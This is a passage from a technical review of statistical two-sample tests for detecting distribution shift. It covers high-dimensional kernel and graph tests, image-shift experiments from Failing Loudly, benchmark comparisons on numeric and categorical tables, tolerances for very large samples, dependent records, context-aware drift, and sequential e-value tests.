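The experiments used 250 cases in each sample and kept the change fixed while adding features. Each table entry shows the power with 60 features, then with 500. The "learned witness" test uses a kernel method to learn a function from part of the data, then uses the rest to compare the function's average in the two samples.

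| What changed | Neural Wasserstein | MMD | Energy distance | Deep kernel | Learned witness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averages, mostly of one feature | 91% → 68% | 91% → 34% | 91% → 35% | 38% → 12% | 74% → 17% |
| Variances, mostly of one feature | 100% → 100% | 96% → 7% | 51% → 6% | 88% → 8% | 98% → 15% |
| Shape of five features | 100% → 100% | 100% → 8% | 36% → 7% | 100% → 9% | 100% → 97% |
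| Relations among 60 features | 100% → 100% | 94% → 5% | 33% → 5% | 100% → 6% | 100% → 98% |

The deep kernel lost nearly all its power, much as MMD did. A flexible network trained on a limited number of cases probably can't find the few features that matter among 500.

The neural Wasserstein test did far better, but in the first two rows almost the whole change was in one feature, which is the kind of pattern its penalty favours. Hu and Lin's guarantees also depend on how many features are needed to reveal the difference. If a few are enough, the size of the difference that the test needs depends on the total number of features only through its logarithm. Without that assumption, it grows roughly in proportion to the number of features. A version with a stricter limit on how many features each direction uses had a false positive rate of 7% in one of two settings, slightly above the intended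 5%.

The result depends on how the data are split, so Hu and Lin suggest combining the p-values from 5 to 10 random splits. Using more splits added little power.

### When extra features help

Extra features can also make a shift easier to detect if they change too. In *Dimension Changes the Scale-Signal Channel in Nearest-Neighbor Two-Sample Testing*, Chen (2026) studied a graph-based test that links every case to its nearest neighbour. The test counts the links within each sample and uses the sum and difference of the two counts.

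When one sample is more spread out than the other in every feature and there are many features, cases from the tighter sample lie closer to the centre, so they are often the nearest neighbours of cases from both samples. Links within the tighter sample become more common and links within the wider sample become rarer, but the total number of within-sample links hardly changes. If the samples are the same size, a test that counts only the links between them depends on that total alone and would usually miss the shift.

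With 100 cases per sample and 100 normal features, Chen's test detected an 8% increase in every standard deviation 97% of the time. It detected a shift of length 2 in the mean 66% of the time. As the number of features rose from 2 to 100, the signal grew for the change in spread but shrank for the shift in the mean.

Only the shift in the mean is a fair comparison by Reddi and colleagues' standard, because its KL divergence is 2 for any number of features. For the change in spread, the KL divergence rises from about 0.01 with 2 features to 0.62 with 100, because every feature adds evidence. Chen also proved that no test can detect a change in spread much smaller than 1/√(Nd), where N is the total number of cases and d is the number of features. This limit is about 0.7% here and falls as features are added.

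Under the approximation used for the first table, MMD would detect Chen's shift in the mean almost every time, but the change in spread only about 30% of the time. An analyst worried about both kinds of change could run both tests, each at half the significance level.

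## Which methods detect a shift from few examples?

An analyst with many features but few new cases can reduce the features to a handful of numbers and test those instead. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser and colleagues tried this on two collections of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits with 784 pixels each) and CIFAR-10 (colour photographs with 3,072 values each). They altered the current images in ten ways and recorded how often each method rejected the null hypothesis at the 0.05 level, using between 10 and 10,000 current images.

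### Reducing each image to a few numbers

They fitted each reduction on training images, applied it to the current images and to separate validation images (the reference sample), and compared the two sets of reduced values. Keeping the training images out of the comparison makes sense because a network usually fits them more closely than new images, so its outputs could differ between the samples even without a shift.

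They tried four kinds of reduction:

- the first 32 principal components, which hold about 80% of the variance in CIFAR-10
- 32 random projections, each a sum of pixel values with random weights, most of them zero
- 32 numbers from an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to rebuild each image from a few numbers in its middle layer (they also tried an untrained one with random weights)
- the ten probabilities that an image classifier assigns to the ten possible digits or objects.

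They ran separate KS tests with a Bonferroni correction and a single MMD test with shuffled labels on each reduction and on the raw pixels. They also applied a chi-squared test to the classifier's predicted classes and trained a new network for a classifier two-sample test.

The image classifier's probabilities cost nothing extra if the classifier is already in use. There is also a theoretical reason to expect them to work under label shift. The share of images that the classifier assigns to class j is

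Σₖ C(j|k) q(k)

where q(k) is the share of images whose true class is k, and C(j|k) is the probability that the classifier labels an image of class k as j. Label shift changes q(k) but not C. If the matrix C is invertible, a change in the true class shares always changes the shares of predictions, as Lipton and colleagues had shown. Covariate shift comes with no such guarantee.

Any of these reductions can hide a shift because each one maps many different inputs to the same few numbers. Suppose a lender replaces each applicant's income and debt with the difference between them. If both rise by $5,000 for every applicant, the difference stays the same. Principal components hide a change at right angles to the components kept, and a classifier's probabilities hide any change that training has made the classifier insensitive to.

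Rabanser and colleagues speculate that such shifts are very unlikely unless someone designs them. This is plausible for exact cancellation, but with few examples a reduction can hide a shift just by shrinking it. When they added the faintest noise to the images, KS tests on the classifier's probabilities detected the shift in only 10% of comparisons, even with 10,000 images.

### Detection rates on images

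The table gives the share of comparisons in which each method detected a shift, by the number of current images.

| What the test compares | KS, 10 | KS, 100 | KS, 1,000 | MMD, 10 | MMD, 100 | MMD, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 0.03 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| Principal components | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.55 |
| Random projections | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.54 |
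| Untrained autoencoder | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Trained autoencoder | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.59 |
| Classifier's probabilities | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.16 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

The chi-squared test on predicted classes reached 0.03, 0.22 and 0.46. The classifier two-sample test reached 0.01, 0.21 and 0.51.

Each rate pools 300 comparisons, one for each combination of ten kinds of shift, three shares of affected images, two datasets and five random splits. The method with a rate of 0.47 detected some kinds of shift almost every time and others almost never, so 47% isn't its chance of detecting any particular shift. Gaps of a few points between methods mean little, because the five splits reuse the same images.

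KS tests on the classifier's probabilities did best overall, partly because they need a smaller Bonferroni correction. With 100 images in each sample, the KS distance has to exceed 0.24 for ten probabilities and 0.32 for 784 pixels. But the correction doesn't fully explain the result, because 32 principal components did no better than raw pixels even though their threshold is only 0.27. The main reason is probably that the classifier's probabilities become less concentrated on one class when an image is rotated or distorted. The chi-squared test uses only the predicted class, which discards that information and would explain why it did so much worse.

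MMD performed poorly on the same probabilities, probably because of the median heuristic. A confident classifier gives nearly all the probability to one class, so two images of different classes are about √2 apart. With ten equally common classes, about 90% of pairs differ in class, so the median distance is also close to √2. The value of such a wide kernel barely changes when confidence drops from 0.999 to 0.98. The KS test depends only on the order of the values, so it can detect such a drop easily.

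The classifier two-sample test had almost no chance of detecting a shift with ten images per sample. Half of the 20 images are used to train a network, and the binomial test rejects only if that network labels at least nine of the other ten correctly.

### How the size of the shift matters

The next table breaks down the results for KS tests on the classifier's probabilities.

| Shift | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images |
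|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| Medium | 0.14 | 0.38 | 0.66 |
| Large | 0.32 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 10% of images affected | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.54 |
| 50% of images affected | 0.14 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| All images affected | 0.26 | 0.64 | 0.84 |

A small shift might rotate images by up to about 10 degrees, and a large one by up to about 90 degrees. With only 20 images, the tests detected large shifts 54% of the time but never detected small ones.

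The row for 10% of images overstates how well the method works, because two of the ten shifts combine a change to part of the sample with a second change that is always large. In one, every current image comes from a single class, however many images the researchers also distort. The tests detected these two shifts nearly every time with 100 images. For the other eight, the detection rate when a tenth of the images change is below about 10% with 100 images and a little over 40% with 1,000. Rabanser and colleagues suggest looking for individual outliers instead when so few images are affected.

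Some of the missed shifts were too small for any method to find. One kind of shift removed some or all of the images of a single class, which is a label shift. Removing a tenth of a class's images lowers its share from 10% to 9.1%, a total variation of about 0.009, and even the best possible classifier in a two-sample test would be only 50.5% accurate. Removing the whole class gives a total variation of 0.10. KS tests on the probabilities detected shifts of this kind in 7% of comparisons with 100 images, 40% with 1,000 and 70% with 10,000.

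### Shifts in COIL-100 and in MNIST itself

COIL-100 contains photographs of 100 objects, each seen from all sides. Rabanser and colleagues put the views from 0 to 175 degrees in the reference sample and those from 180 to 355 degrees in the current one. Turning an object doesn't change what it is, so this is a covariate shift in the strict sense. The tests detected the shift, and they detected none when the researchers shuffled the views between the samples. But the shift was harmless, since the classifier was no less accurate on the new views.

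The tests also found a shift between MNIST's official sets of 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, a split that many users treat as random. The researchers had trained a network to separate the two samples, and they noticed many sixes among the images it rated as most different. A KS test comparing the sixes from the two sets gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, far below their Bonferroni threshold of 6.3 × 10⁻⁵. The training sixes lean slightly further to the right, and the test sixes are more open and centred.

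They chose the digit after looking at the data, and the threshold corrects only for the number of pixels. That hardly matters here, because correcting for every combination of the ten digits and 784 pixels would give a threshold of 0.05 / 7,840, or 6.4 × 10⁻⁶, which is still more than 20,000 times the p-value.

The assumption that the images are independent is a bigger problem. Each writer contributed many digits to MNIST, and different people wrote the training and test images. One person's sixes tend to lean the same way, so 1,000 sixes provide less evidence than 1,000 independent cases. The true p-value is therefore larger than 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, by an unknown amount. The finding is good evidence that the split is not a random division of images, but it doesn't show that the two groups of writers came from different populations.

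The difference is also modest. With MNIST's 5,918 training sixes and 958 test sixes, the p-value corresponds to a KS distance of about 0.12. The researchers' own check suggested that the shift does not harm the classifier.

### An attempt to reproduce the results

Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, reproduced part of this experiment before applying the methods to data from the online retailer Trendyol. They reimplemented KS tests on raw pixels, KS tests on random projections, and MMD. The average absolute difference from the published detection rates was between 0.030 and 0.053, depending on the method.

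The largest discrepancies were for random projections, where the new rates were lower by 0.140 with 10 images and by 0.137 with 1,000. Pullu and colleagues attribute the gap at 10 images to KS p-values, which can take only a few values in tiny samples. If both samples have ten images, only a KS distance of 0.9 or 1 is significant after a correction for 32 projections. They could not fully explain the gap at 1,000. They also didn't rerun KS tests on the classifier's probabilities, so their work supports the published figures for three weaker methods but not the original study's main finding.

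Their averages combine datasets with very different detection rates. With 1,000 images, all three methods detected every combined shift on MNIST but only about 60% on CIFAR-10. When part of a class was missing, MMD detected the shift in 60% of comparisons on MNIST and 27% on CIFAR-10, while the KS tests detected it in at most 27% and 13%.

Adversarial changes, which alter each pixel slightly to make a classifier give the wrong answer, were the hardest to detect. On CIFAR-10, both kinds of KS test missed all of them and MMD detected 7%. In the original study, KS tests on the classifier's probabilities detected 83% of adversarial shifts with 1,000 images, averaged over both datasets. The comparison isn't exact, but it makes sense that testing these probabilities would work better, since the attack is meant to change them.

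The classifier's probabilities had no such advantage for faint noise. When Pullu and colleagues made every image noisy, the median p-value for KS tests on raw pixels fell below 0.05 with 50 images. It took 200 images when half were noisy and 10,000 when a tenth were. MNIST probably makes the noise easier to detect from raw pixels because its background is pure black. Even faint noise gives a background pixel a KS distance of about 0.5 if every image is affected, although a classifier can still classify the digit correctly.

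The study also checked two faster methods on 60 comparisons in which nothing had changed. MMD with random Fourier features had a false positive rate consistent with 5% at every sample size. The sliced Wasserstein distance with a fixed threshold of 0.05 raised a false alarm in at least half of the comparisons. Like PSI, this distance needs a threshold that depends on the sample size.

### A neutral comparison on numeric tables

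Researchers usually compare tests when proposing a new one, which gives them a reason to choose examples where it does well. *An Empirical Comparison of Methods for Quantifying the Similarity of Numeric Datasets* (Stolte, Rahnenführer and Bommert, 2026) instead compares 36 existing methods. The researchers simulated pairs of samples with 2, 10 or 50 features and a combined 50 to 1,000 cases, split evenly or 20 to 80. The simulated changes affected averages, spread, correlations or the shape of the distributions.

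Running a permutation test for every method would have taken too long, so they computed each statistic on 500 pairs of samples with no shift and set the threshold at the value that 5% of those pairs exceeded. They then calculated the fraction of 500 shifted pairs that exceeded it. This fraction closely resembles power, but the threshold comes from a known reference distribution, which an analyst with real data doesn't have. They therefore measured how well each statistic separates shifted from unshifted samples, but did not test the p-values that software would report.

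A test by Ludwig Baringhaus and Carsten Franz came first overall. It replaces the distances in the energy distance with a function φ of the squared distance:

2 E φ(‖x − y‖²) − E φ(‖x − x′‖²) − E φ(‖y − y′‖²)

One of the best versions uses φ(z) = 1 − 1/(1 + z)². The leading 1 cancels in the formula, which leaves MMD² with the kernel 1/(1 + ‖x − y‖²)². The top method is therefore a form of MMD, although ordinary MMD with default settings did not reach the top three. The kernel has a fixed scale of 1, which suits simulated features with variances close to 1. An analyst with real data would have to standardise the features first.

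The second-best method was a graph-based test that uses five minimum spanning trees instead of one. It combines the links within each sample in two ways, as a weighted sum and as a difference, and uses whichever result is more extreme. The third was DISCO, which is related to the energy distance and can raise distances to a power such as 0.5.

No method was best for every kind of change. DISCO did best when averages changed. Ball divergence, which compares the shares of the two samples that fall inside many different balls, did best when the spread changed. Graph-based tests with many links per case did best when correlations changed. All the methods did badly on small changes in how heavy the tails were.

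The Wasserstein distance ranked near the bottom mainly because the software could not handle samples of unequal size, and the scoring counted missing results as complete failures. A test that divides the space into boxes also had missing results with 50 features, because there were too many boxes to list. The method that estimates the Jeffreys divergence, the quantity behind PSI, failed in every repetition of some scenarios. A classifier two-sample test based on nearest neighbours performed poorly even when it ran without errors.

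### What the sets of four and six methods cover

Stolte and colleagues called a method acceptable in a scenario if its average detection rate was within about 0.1 of the best method's. The version of the Baringhaus–Franz test described above was acceptable in almost 70% of scenarios. Adding three methods raised the coverage to 90%:

- the graph-based test that came second
- a version of the energy distance that replaces each case with a multivariate rank
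- a kernel test that looks separately at the average similarity within each sample, so it can notice when one sample becomes tighter or more spread out.

Adding two more methods raised it to 95%. One sorts the pooled cases into clusters and checks whether cluster membership depends on the sample. The other uses only the difference between the within-sample similarities. On its own, the second method was one of the weakest overall, but it was among the best at detecting changes in skewness, which the first four methods often missed.

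A coverage of 90% means that in 90% of scenarios, at least one of the four methods came close to the best available result. That result may itself have been poor, so coverage is not the percentage of shifts detected. An analyst who runs all four methods also has to correct for multiple testing, which reduces power, and the coverage figures don't account for this loss. The researchers chose the sets of methods using the same scenarios on which they measured coverage, so coverage would probably be lower on new data.

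The study is also a poor guide to the effect of adding features, because the size of the shift changes with the number of features. Reddi and colleagues keep the KL divergence constant, and by that standard only the changes in the averages of normal features are a fair comparison. The table gives the KL divergence for three of the simulated changes, all with normal features.

| Change | 2 features | 50 features |
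|---|---|---|
| Averages move by a total distance of 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Largest increase in spread | 1.0 | 0.03 |
| Every correlation rises from 0 to 0.2 | 0.02 | 4.3 |

When Stolte and colleagues changed the spread, they kept the total change in volume the same for any number of features. Each variance therefore roughly triples with two features but rises by only 5% with 50. Their changes to the correlations instead grow in total with more features, because every pair changes and 50 features have 1,225 pairs. The finding that most methods did better with fewer features depends partly on these choices.

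### The companion study on categories

In *An Empirical Comparison of Methods for Quantifying the Similarity of Categorical Datasets*, Stolte, Rahnenführer and Bommert (2026) applied the same approach to 12 methods and to features with two or five categories. They recommend Friedman and Rafsky's graph-based test as the best compromise for two samples. Their preferred version uses five trees instead of one and deals with ties by including every link that appears in any of the equally short trees, so the result does not depend on which tree the software chooses.

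The constrained minimum distance, which compares the samples' averages on each feature, did even better in many comparisons with equal sample sizes. But it needs a list of every possible combination of feature values. With 50 features of five categories each, there are about 9 × 10³⁴ combinations, too many to list.

It was also nearly the worst method when one category became more common at the expense of another. The simulations numbered these categories 4 and 5, so if category 4 grows from 20% to 30% and category 5 shrinks from 20% to 10%, the average falls only from 3.0 to 2.9. Classifier two-sample tests did comparatively better on this change, but graph-based tests beat them.

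A random forest test was competitive when the samples were equal in size but failed completely when one was four times as large as the other, as Hediger and colleagues' theory predicts for a classifier that can score well by always predicting the larger sample. Most methods improved as the number of features grew, but each added feature had also shifted, which made the true difference between the samples larger.

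### Why images and tables may favour different methods

The experiments on images and on simulated numeric tables have few methods in common. MMD and classifier two-sample tests appear in both, but with different settings. Separate KS tests with a Bonferroni correction did best on images, but the comparison on tables left them out. *Failing Loudly* did not include the energy distance or the graph-based tests that did well on tables.

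The dimensionality reduction that works best for images may not be available for tabular data. An image classifier trained on 40,000 or more examples reduces thousands of pixel values to ten informative probabilities. A lender's model usually outputs a single probability of default, and many different changes in the applicants can leave its distribution almost unchanged. A KS test on that output takes little compute and is still worth running, but the result for images is weak evidence that it would outperform a test on the features.

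Both sets of experiments also focus on shifts that affect many features. Rotating an image changes hundreds of pixels, and the shifts in the simulated tables involve every feature. Neither set covers the common case where only one feature shifts, such as when a sensor breaks or a question on a form is reworded. Testing each feature separately has an advantage in that case. The simulated tables also had no missing values and did not mix numbers and categories.

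The studies agree that classifier two-sample tests are a poor choice for very small samples. On images, they caught up with most of the other methods only at around 500 to 1,000 images. On numeric tables, Stolte and colleagues' decision rules for changes in averages recommend a random forest only for 50 features and 1,000 cases split evenly.

An analyst can run a similar experiment on their own reference data. They draw two random samples of the size they expect to have, alter one in ways that would affect the model, and test for a shift with each method. They repeat this a few hundred times and count how often each method detects the shift. Repeating the experiment without the alteration gives each method's false positive rate. The results apply only to the alterations tested, but they are based on the analyst's own features and expected sample size.

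## What goes wrong with very large, dependent or repeated samples?

The stated false positive rate of a two-sample test depends on the cases being independent and the analyst testing only once. Companies that monitor models rarely meet these conditions, because they log many related records and check them every day. Even when the conditions hold, a test on a very large sample can reject the null hypothesis because of a difference too small to act on.

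### Differences too small to matter

Du Pisanie and colleagues imagine a lender whose development sample of 100,000 customers is 50% men and whose later sample of the same size is 50.5% men. The KS test gives a p-value of 0.15%, so it rejects at any usual significance level, although most lenders would call this population stable. That p-value is calculated with the reference share fixed at exactly 50%. If the reference sample is also a random draw, the p-value is about 2.5%, still significant at the 5% level, and it would fall to about 10⁻¹² with a million customers in each sample.

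Samples of this size are common in banking. According to du Pisanie and colleagues, a typical South African bank can easily score more than 10,000 customers a month for a new product, and the department that sets aside money for bad loans often re-scores millions.

A result is *statistically significant* if chance alone would rarely produce it, and *practically significant* if it is large enough to matter. An effect size measures only how large a difference is, whatever the number of cases. For a category with reference share pᵢ and current share qᵢ, du Pisanie and colleagues use

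|qᵢ − pᵢ| / √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ))

which is 0.005/0.5 = 0.01 for the change in gender. They average this over a feature's categories, weighted by the reference shares, and suggest treating an average above 0.1 as practically significant. That cut-off has little support. When they moved five percentage points of customers between categories in six simulated features, four of the six scored below 0.1.

The overlap of the two histograms (one minus the total variation distance) was 99.5% for the change in gender. For the six simulated features, the overlap was between 93% and 96%, close to the true 95%. PSI ranged from 0.008 to 0.024 for the same features, a threefold spread for shifts of the same size.

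Neither measure allows for chance, so a small sample can produce a large effect size or a low overlap when nothing has changed. A tolerance test does allow for chance. The analyst first chooses δ, the largest acceptable difference, and raises an alarm only after rejecting the hypothesis that the true difference is at most δ. To confirm that the population is stable, the analyst uses an *equivalence test*, which has to reject the hypothesis that the difference is δ or more.

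For a single share, a confidence interval is enough for both tests. Suppose the share of men rises by half a percentage point between two samples of 100,000 customers each. The 90% interval for the rise is 0.13 to 0.87 points. If the tolerance δ is one point, the whole interval lies within the tolerance, and the analyst can confirm stability at the 0.05 level. With 1,000 customers in each sample, the interval for the same rise is −3.2 to 4.2 points, so the analyst can neither raise an alarm nor confirm stability, and needs more data.

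Du Pisanie and colleagues also review a simpler rule that compares δ with the largest relative change in any category's share. This rule can easily give the wrong result when a category is small. In one simulation, an income group grew by chance from 3% to 3.7% of customers, a relative change of 24%. The rule therefore flagged income at δ = 0.2, although its distribution had not changed.

### Are tolerances arbitrary?

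An analyst who finds a tolerance of one percentage point no better justified than the traditional PSI cut-off of 0.25 still has a tolerance when using an ordinary test, because the sample size determines one. For a share near 50%, the smallest significant difference is about 4.4 percentage points with 1,000 cases in each sample, 0.44 with 100,000 and 0.04 with ten million. Some analysts test a random subsample to avoid trivial rejections, but this only increases the implied tolerance by discarding data.

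An explicit tolerance, δ, can at least reflect how much money an error would lose. Du Pisanie and colleagues recommend a smaller δ when a lender stands to lose more from an inaccurate model. In an invented example, 6% of men and 4% of women default, so a rise of half a percentage point in the share of men adds about ten defaults per 100,000 loans. A lender that would act only on 100 extra defaults per 100,000 loans could set δ at five percentage points.

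This reply is convincing for one feature with a known link to losses. It is much weaker for MMD or another distance over hundreds of features, because nobody knows which value would correspond to 100 extra defaults. Setting tolerances for a few important features is easier to defend.

### Records that depend on one another

A hospital's sample of 1,000 readings may come from only 20 patients, with 50 readings each. Suppose that two readings from the same patient have a correlation of 0.1. For estimating an average, the effective sample size is

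n / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) = 1,000 / (1 + 49 × 0.1) ≈ 170

where k is the number of readings per patient and ρ is the correlation. More readings from the same patients add little. Even with a million readings, the effective size would stay below 20/0.1 = 200.

Treating the 1,000 readings as independent makes the standard error 2.4 times too small. If both samples have this structure and contain different patients, a test comparing their averages at the 0.05 level will reject about 42% of the time when nothing has changed.

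Shuffling individual readings does not solve the problem, because the readings are not exchangeable. In the real data, all of a patient's readings are in the same sample, but shuffling spreads them over both. The shuffled samples therefore resemble each other more than two real groups of patients would, so the threshold is too low and the test rejects too often. If the same patients contribute equally to both samples, the test instead rejects too rarely.

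Correlation over time causes a similar problem. Suppose hourly readings from a sensor have a correlation of 0.9 with the previous hour's, and the correlation shrinks by the same factor with each further hour. Then 1,000 readings give about as much information about the average as 53 independent ones.

The usual remedy is *block permutation*, in which the analyst groups related records into blocks and shuffles the sample labels of whole blocks. In the hospital example, each patient is a block. In a time series, a block could be a week, so that every block includes both weekdays and weekends. The test is valid if the blocks are exchangeable, so a slow seasonal trend across weeks would still cause false alarms.

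Block permutation needs enough blocks to produce a small p-value. If an analyst compares one current week with 12 reference weeks, there are only 13 ways to choose which week is "current", so the p-value can't fall below 1/13, or about 0.077. Reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 reference weeks, however many records each week contains.

### Changes that the analyst expects

Sometimes the current sample differs from the reference sample for a known reason. Cobb and Van Looveren (2022), in *Context-Aware Drift Detection*, give the example of a wildlife camera. The training photographs cover day and night, while the latest batch was taken only at night and shows only wolves and owls. An ordinary test would raise an alarm every night. Making the test less sensitive would stop the alarms but also hide real changes, such as owls appearing at midday.

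They propose testing whether the inputs have changed *given* a context that the analyst specifies, such as the time of day:

1. Record the context of every case in both samples.
2. Train a classifier to estimate, from the context alone, the probability that a case belongs to the current sample.
3. Compute a version of MMD that mainly compares cases with similar contexts, averaged over contexts that occur in the current sample.
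4. Give every case a new random label, using the probabilities from step 2, and recompute the statistic. Repeat this many times to find the p-value.

Step 4 replaces the ordinary shuffle. When the current batch was taken at night, a photograph taken at noon will almost never be labelled "current". The relabelled batches therefore also consist mostly of night photographs, and darkness no longer counts as evidence of a shift.

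In simulations, ordinary tests rejected far too often after even a slight narrowing of the context, while the new test's false positive rate stayed close to the intended level. Cobb and Van Looveren also tried selecting reference cases with matching contexts. This mostly avoided false alarms when the context was a single number, but it had less power than the new test, and it failed when the context was a model's predicted probabilities for six groups of photographs. The new test was more powerful than ordinary MMD when one or two of the six groups had changed, and about equally powerful when three or more had.

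The method needs reference cases for every context in the current sample. It would work for the hour of the day but not for the calendar date, because no reference case has today's date. It also assumes that cases are independent once their context is known, so repeated records of one patient remain a problem.

The test is designed to ignore changes in the context itself. If a camera starts to operate mainly at night and its model performs poorly in the dark, accuracy will fall but the test will not raise an alarm. Analysts who use it should also monitor how common each context is.

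### A test on 137.5 million rows

Pullu and colleagues tested several detectors on a table that feeds product recommendations at Trendyol, an online retailer. The table has about 137.5 million rows, but 148 of its 158 numeric columns contain only zeros. The researchers kept the other ten, three of which were identifiers, and added an artificial yes/no label.

They divided the rows into 50 consecutive blocks of about 2.75 million and compared each with a fixed reference table. From the thirtieth block on, they changed how some of the labels depended on the other columns. They tried four patterns over time, including sudden and gradual change, each in a strong and a weak version.

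The inputs never changed, so this was not covariate shift. The tests could detect the change only because the label was one of the columns they compared. The study is therefore evidence about running tests at this scale, not about detecting a shift in inputs.

The table shows how often each test rejected. "Undrifted" means only that the researchers had not changed any labels in a block.

| Test | Blocks with strong drift | Blocks with weak drift | Undrifted blocks |
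|---|---|---|---|
| KS on each column | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| KS on random projections | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Exact MMD | 100% | 100% | 98.4% |
| Approximate MMD, calibrated threshold | 80.4% | 0% | 3.2% |
| Sliced Wasserstein, fixed threshold | 82.7% | 13.7% | about 10% |

The column-by-column KS test failed because of two identifier columns, one with about 183,000 distinct values and one with 5.9 million. Their KS distance was about 0.20 in every block, compared with about 0.06 for the altered label. The test used 10,000 reference rows and 20,000 current rows, so its threshold after a Bonferroni correction for 11 columns would be about 0.021. The label change was large enough to detect, but the identifiers caused a rejection whether or not the label had changed.

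A KS test keeps its false positive rate even for identifiers, which have many distinct values, if both samples are random draws from one population. But Pullu and colleagues took the first rows of the reference table and of each block. The first rows of a table often belong together, for example because a company added them at the same time, and identifiers can reflect this. The researchers did not rerun the test with random samples or without the identifiers, so they could not separate the two causes.

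They suspect that exact MMD failed because its bandwidth varied between blocks. But a permutation test keeps its false positive rate at any fixed bandwidth if the rows are exchangeable, so the sampling is a more likely explanation. The same code had worked on randomly split images.

The approximate MMD test, which used random Fourier features, did better partly because its threshold came from the data. The researchers computed the statistic for the 29 undrifted blocks of one scenario and set the threshold near the highest value. This sensibly allows for ordinary variation between periods, since a new block has to differ from the reference more than earlier blocks did to be flagged.

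However, the 3.2% is not a reliable false positive rate. Each scenario's rate matches a single alarm among 29 undrifted blocks, or among 38 when the drift came and went. The alarm almost certainly came from the same block each time, because all the scenarios use the same underlying rows and one block stood out in every scenario. That block also largely determined the threshold.

The detector was right to flag the block. The block's product collections contained 23.4 items on average, compared with 19.6 in the reference data, and its similarity scores were 11% to 13% lower. Pullu and colleagues suggest that the block contained a batch of collections added at the same time, or a particular product category. They had ordered the rows by a scrambled version of the collection identifier, so a block of 2.75 million independent rows should have matched the rest almost exactly. The rows were therefore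 probably dependent in some way.

The weak drift changed the labels one-eighteenth as much as the strong drift. MMD² grows with the square of the change, so the weak drift's signal was about 320 times smaller. The study included no intermediate sizes, so its results can't show where detection begins.

### Testing every day

If the distribution doesn't change, thirty independent daily tests at the 0.05 level have a 79% chance (1 − 0.95³⁰) of producing at least one false alarm. In practice, the tests usually share a reference sample. If that sample is unusual, many of the tests will reject, so false alarms tend to cluster.

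Testing a growing sample repeatedly raises the false positive rate. Xu, Liu and Sutherland (2026), in *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing*, describe a drug trial that finds no significant effect with 100 participants and tests again with 200. Two tests at the 0.05 level have a combined false positive rate of about 8%, and for ten equally spaced tests it is about 19%. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, points out that any fixed-sample test will eventually raise a false alarm if it is repeated forever.

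*Who Drifted* (2026) measured the effect in monitors for language models that grade other systems' answers. A z-test on the most recent data, which the paper calls the industry default, raised a false alarm on 75% of stable streams in one dataset and 67% in another.

An analyst who plans a year of daily tests could apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by 365. For the KS test, this raises the threshold by about 60%, so each day's samples need about 2.6 times as many cases to detect the same distance. The correction also limits the overall chance of a false alarm only for that year.

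### Betting against "no change"

*Sequential tests* stay valid however often the analyst looks at the data. Shekhar and Ramdas (2021), in *Nonparametric Two-Sample Testing by Betting*, build one from an imaginary game. A player starts with a wealth of 1 and repeats three steps:

1. Before seeing the next pair of cases, choose a function f with values between −½ and ½, and a stake λ between 0 and 1.
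2. Draw one reference case x and one current case y.
3. Multiply the wealth by 1 + λ(f(x) − f(y)).

If P equals Q, f(x) and f(y) have the same average, so the expected multiplier is 1 and no strategy can make a profit on average. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the wealth *ever* reaches 1/α is then at most α, so the analyst rejects at the 0.05 level as soon as the wealth reaches 20, without any shuffling.

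In the earlier example, car ownership rises from 50% to 60%. The player sets f to −½ for car owners and ½ for everyone else, and stakes 0.2. The wealth grows by 20% if only the current customer owns a car, which has a probability of 0.3, and shrinks by 20% if only the reference customer does, which has a probability of 0.2. Otherwise it stays the same. The wealth therefore tends to grow by about 1% per pair and reaches 20 after about 300 pairs on average. If ownership had not changed, growth and shrinkage would be equally likely.

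The player's wealth is an *e-value*, a number that is never negative and averages at most 1 under the null hypothesis. Large e-values are evidence against the hypothesis. If each new e-value averages at most 1 under the null whatever happened before, the analyst can multiply them and the product is also an e-value. The product of ordinary p-values is not a valid p-value.

Nobody knows the best f in advance, so Shekhar and Ramdas estimate it from the pairs seen so far, using the MMD witness function. The choice of f can use all past data but not the pair the player is about to bet on.

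### What a sequential test costs

Sequential tests have less power than a single test at a planned sample size. With 300 pairs, a one-sided fixed-sample test would detect the change in car ownership about 80% of the time. The betting test would detect it by then a little over 60% of the time, even with the ideal stake. But it can stop early when the shift is large and continue when the shift is small. For kernel tests, Shekhar and Ramdas proved that the smallest MMD their test reliably detects with n pairs shrinks like √(log n / n), slightly slower than the 1/√n of a fixed-sample test.

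A long stable period can delay detection. If the player in the example kept staking 0.2 while nothing changed, the wealth would typically shrink to about 0.00004 after 1,000 pairs. Once ownership rose, the wealth would take about another 1,000 pairs to return to 1. Better strategies lower the stake when the player is not winning, which reduces the loss. Restarting the game every quarter also helps, but each restart brings another 5% chance of a false alarm.

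The reference sample can also run out. Each round uses a new reference case, so an analyst with 10,000 reference cases can play at most 10,000 rounds. Reusing cases would make the game unfair, because the player could exploit chance features of that sample.

Xu and colleagues recently recovered some of the lost power by choosing stakes differently. Many strategies choose a stake from the results of earlier bets, which were made with poorer estimates of f. Xu and colleagues instead leave out each past pair in turn, estimate f from the others and check how that estimate would have done on the missing pair. They also lower the stakes while the estimates are still uncertain, which gives up some power early on but usually raises it later. Over 1,000 runs per problem, power improved by more than five percentage points on some problems compared with two standard strategies. The strategy assumes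 independent cases from distributions that don't change during the test.

In *Who Drifted*, an e-value method stayed within its false alarm limit and detected shifts sooner than a classical detector calibrated on past data. Farran's monitor for a model's predicted probabilities detected changes about as often as the best alternatives, but took much longer when the change affected only part of the input space.

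### Confirming stability over time

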